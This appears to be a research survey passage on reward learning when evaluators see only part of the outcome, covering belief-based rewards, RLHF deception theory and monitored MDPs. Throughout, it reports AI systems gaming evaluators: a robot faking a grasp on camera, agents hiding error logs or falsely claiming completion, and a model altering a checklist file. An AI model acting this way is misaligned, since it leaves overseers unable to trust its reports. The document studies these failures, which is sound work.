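One solution is to compute reward from the whole history of observations and actions. Such a function can give reward only for the right sequence of actions, such as one step up and one to the right. But a designer who already knows the right sequence could program it directly.

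Another solution, which Everitt and colleagues take from Hibbard (2012), is to compute reward from the agent's beliefs about the state. An agent that sticks a false diamond to its camera still believes that the goal area is empty, so it earns nothing. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly. In a neural network, beliefs are patterns of activations, and the same pattern can mean different things in different networks. If the reward function misinterprets some patterns, the agent can earn reward by producing them.

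The agent's beliefs also have to contain the relevant information. In environments that are random or unfamiliar to the agent, this requires observations that sometimes reveal its progress on the task. If nothing the robot can observe depends on whether the cupboard is clean, its beliefs cannot track whether it is clean.

Everitt and colleagues suggest that a reward function can encourage the agent to gather evidence by rewarding it only when success is clear. This reward would no longer equal the expected true reward. If the lamp agent were rewarded only when its belief was above 0.99, it would need three "bright" readings in a row, although one was enough when it could look only once.

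Finally, the agent must have no incentive to change the model that produces its beliefs. An agent that accounts for future model updates when it plans may try to prevent them, because a new model could represent the same belief differently and lead to different rewards. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by having the agent plan as if it will always use its current model. They prove that such an agent has no incentive to influence later models if the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. Their paper contains no experiments, so it does not show whether anyone can read a trained network's beliefs accurately enough.

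### Reward from another observer's view

People can also supply the reward by judging what an agent has done. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, an evaluator compares recordings of the agent's behaviour and chooses which they prefer. A model learns to predict these choices, and its predictions become the reward.

In a well-known failure from 2017, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, explain that evaluators watching a video of the simulation sometimes thought the hand had grasped the object and gave the robot positive feedback.

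*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a theory of cases in which the agent observes the true state but the evaluator sees only part of it. The evaluator compares recordings of the agent's behaviour, forms a belief about what happened in each, and tends to prefer the one with the higher expected reward under that belief. A learning algorithm built on the assumption that the evaluator saw everything trains the agent to maximise how good its behaviour looks to the evaluator.

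For a policy π, let J(π) be its average true reward and J_obs(π) the average reward that the evaluator believes it earns. The average overestimate, E⁺(π), comes from episodes that look better than they are, and the average underestimate, E⁻(π), from episodes that look worse. Then

J_obs(π) = J(π) + E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

For example, suppose a real grasp earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. The robot succeeds in 60% of its attempts to grasp a ball, and when it fails, the ball is visibly on the table. A hand holding the ball and a hand in front of the ball look the same on camera, and the evaluator gives this image a 0.8 probability of showing a real grasp.

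| Policy | True reward | Evaluator's estimate | Overestimate | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try to grasp the ball | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Put the hand in front of the ball | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

Training on the evaluator's feedback therefore favours the policy that never grasps the ball.

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure by comparing a policy with the truly best one. In deceptive inflation, the evaluator overestimates the policy's reward more, and the policy looks better. In overjustification, the evaluator underestimates the policy's reward less, but its true reward is lower. They prove that the policy that looks best must show at least one of these failures if it is not truly the best and the truly best policy does not look the best. Their proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation.

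The equation above shows why. The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs but a lower J than the truly best policy, so its E⁺ must be larger or its E⁻ smaller. Putting the hand in front of the ball does both. Here, "deceptive" describes the effect on the evaluator, and the proof does not require intent to deceive.

In one of their examples, an agent installs software while the evaluator reads its log. The agent can hide error messages, and it learns to do so if the evaluator is not suspicious enough of a log without errors. In another, a successful installation leaves no message. If the evaluator is too suspicious when no message appears, the agent learns to produce a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. Similarly, an agent that has finished its task may waste time proving that it has.

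### Correcting for what the evaluator saw

The failure would disappear if the evaluator reasoned perfectly and knew which policy the agent was following. An evaluator who knew that the robot never grasps would give the robot's policy a value of 0, however convincing the image. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. The policy also keeps changing during training, so an evaluator who was right to trust an image at first may be wrong to trust it later.

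Designers could instead correct for the evaluator's mistakes by modelling what the evaluator believes. Lang and colleagues tested this in small experiments with simulated evaluators whose beliefs were known exactly. Ordinary training found the best policy in none of the four cases, while training that accounted for the evaluators' beliefs found it in three, one of them by luck.

Even a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs may not be enough to identify the correct reward. In the ball example, the evaluator's feedback shows that the ambiguous image is worth 0.8 more than an image of the ball on the table. This fits a reward of 1 for holding the ball and 0 for putting a hand in front of it, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. It also fits a reward of 0 for holding the ball and 4 for putting a hand in front of it, because 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. More comparisons of the same two images cannot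 show which reward is correct.

A side view can resolve the ambiguity in the evaluator's feedback. If the evaluator is certain that the side view shows a real grasp and values that grasp at 1, the hand in front of the ball must be worth 0. Lang and colleagues prove that when the feedback leaves no such ambiguity, small errors in the model of the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward.

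In 2025, Lang and Forré made the approach more realistic by describing people's beliefs in terms of features, such as how firmly the hand is holding the ball, since people do not assign probabilities to every possible sequence of states. They show that feedback determines the reward if, roughly, the evaluator's beliefs about different observations are varied enough to separate all the feature combinations that can occur. They propose using large pretrained models to represent these beliefs but do not test the idea.

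### Training and false claims of completion

An agent that reports on its own work gives the evaluator another incomplete source of evidence. Suppose that the agent gets the lamp's rewards, 1 for a correct declaration and −2 for a false one, but the evaluator detects a false declaration only with probability d. An undetected one earns 1, so a false declaration has an expected reward of

(1 − d) − 2d = 1 − 3d

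If the evaluator catches fewer than a third of false claims, the expected reward for a false claim is positive, so the agent does better to claim success than to quit, even when it is certain that it has failed. If the evaluator catches half, the agent should claim success whenever its belief that it has succeeded is above 1/3. That threshold rises to 2/3 when the evaluator catches every false claim.

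Some studies suggest that language models trained on incomplete evidence produce misleading results. Lang and Forré cite a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues, in which a model altered a file so that an unfinished checklist appeared complete to a simulated evaluator. They also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which models led people with limited time or expertise to overrate the models' answers and programs.

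The 2026 experiments on completion reports tested finished models without varying how developers had rewarded them, so they cannot show how many of the false reports came from training. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* provides more direct evidence that rewards affect such judgements, since scoring the agents' stated confidence during training improved their calibration.

### When some rewards are never seen

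In other cases the reward is correct, but the learning algorithm has access to it only some of the time. Amodei and colleagues proposed studying agents that see their reward in only a small fraction of episodes but have to do well in all of them. A cleaning robot might get a detailed human inspection once a week and have to learn which everyday signs predict the result. Hiding dirt under a rug would make those signs less reliable, so a robot trained this way would have a reason not to hide dirt.

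In a monitored Markov decision process (monitored MDP), a separate process called the monitor determines at each step whether the agent observes the reward. The agent has to maximise the true reward, minus any penalty for being monitored, even when it cannot observe that reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the task does not change when a human supervisor leaves the room.

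*Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives the example of a button that turns monitoring on. While monitoring is on, the agent sees its rewards but receives a penalty. Under the best final policy, the agent never presses the button, but it has to press it during training to discover that policy.

In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) tested such agents in a simulated room with eight plants. The agent receives a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor. In one version, it can ask to see its reward at any step for a penalty of 0.2.

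An algorithm that treated unseen rewards as 0 kept asking, because watering a dry plant earned 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 when monitored but was recorded as 0 when unmonitored. The robot that closes its eyes makes the same mistake when it treats an unseen penalty as 0. Another algorithm, which ignored steps with unseen rewards, learned to ask whenever it watered a plant. The most successful algorithm trained a network, called a reward model, to predict the missing rewards, and it soon stopped asking and came close to the best possible score.

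The reward model also worked when the algorithm could observe rewards only in the left half of the room, and the agent learned to water plants in both halves. In theory this task is unsolvable, because nothing the agent observes rules out a penalty for watering plants on the right. The network succeeded because it predicted similar rewards for similar plants.

The same assumption failed when Mohammedalamen and Bowling put four cacti in the right half. Watering a cactus gave a reward of −1, but the algorithm never observed this penalty. The agent watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants, even though its observations distinguished the two.

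A cautious agent can assume the worst about rewards it has never seen. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* describes an agent that avoids a path because it can never observe what the path leads to. This protects it from a snake but may also make it miss a treasure. In the half-monitored room, the same rule could stop the agent from watering any plants on the right.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling use a less extreme form of caution. They train 500 reward models from different random starting points, because such models tend to agree on familiar cases and disagree on unfamiliar ones. At each stage of training, the algorithm draws ten of these models and improves the policy according to either the model that gives it the lowest reward or the average of the five that give it the lowest rewards.

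In the test, the monitored half contained ordinary plants and cacti, so the algorithm could learn about both. The other half also contained new kinds of plant. The table compares an agent that used a single reward model with one trained on the worst of ten.

| Plants in the unmonitored half | Waterings per episode, single model | Waterings per episode, worst of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plants | 4.13 | About 4.8 |
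| New kind that the single-model agent watered most | 4.01 | About 0.8 |
| The other four new kinds | 0 to 0.10 | 0 to about 0.04 |

The cautious agent watered ordinary plants slightly more often and the new plants much less often. Almost all of the reduction came from one new kind of plant, and the single-model average for that kind was very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 8.02). Using the worst five of ten models gave nearly the same results as using the worst one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from combining several models rather than from caution, since a group of models is often more accurate than one.

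This time, the algorithm also had data on the penalty for watering cacti, which it lacked in the test where the agent watered them by mistake. The agent is cautious in this way only when the models disagree. If all 500 had learned only from ordinary plants and all predicted that cacti need water, the agent would still have watered them.
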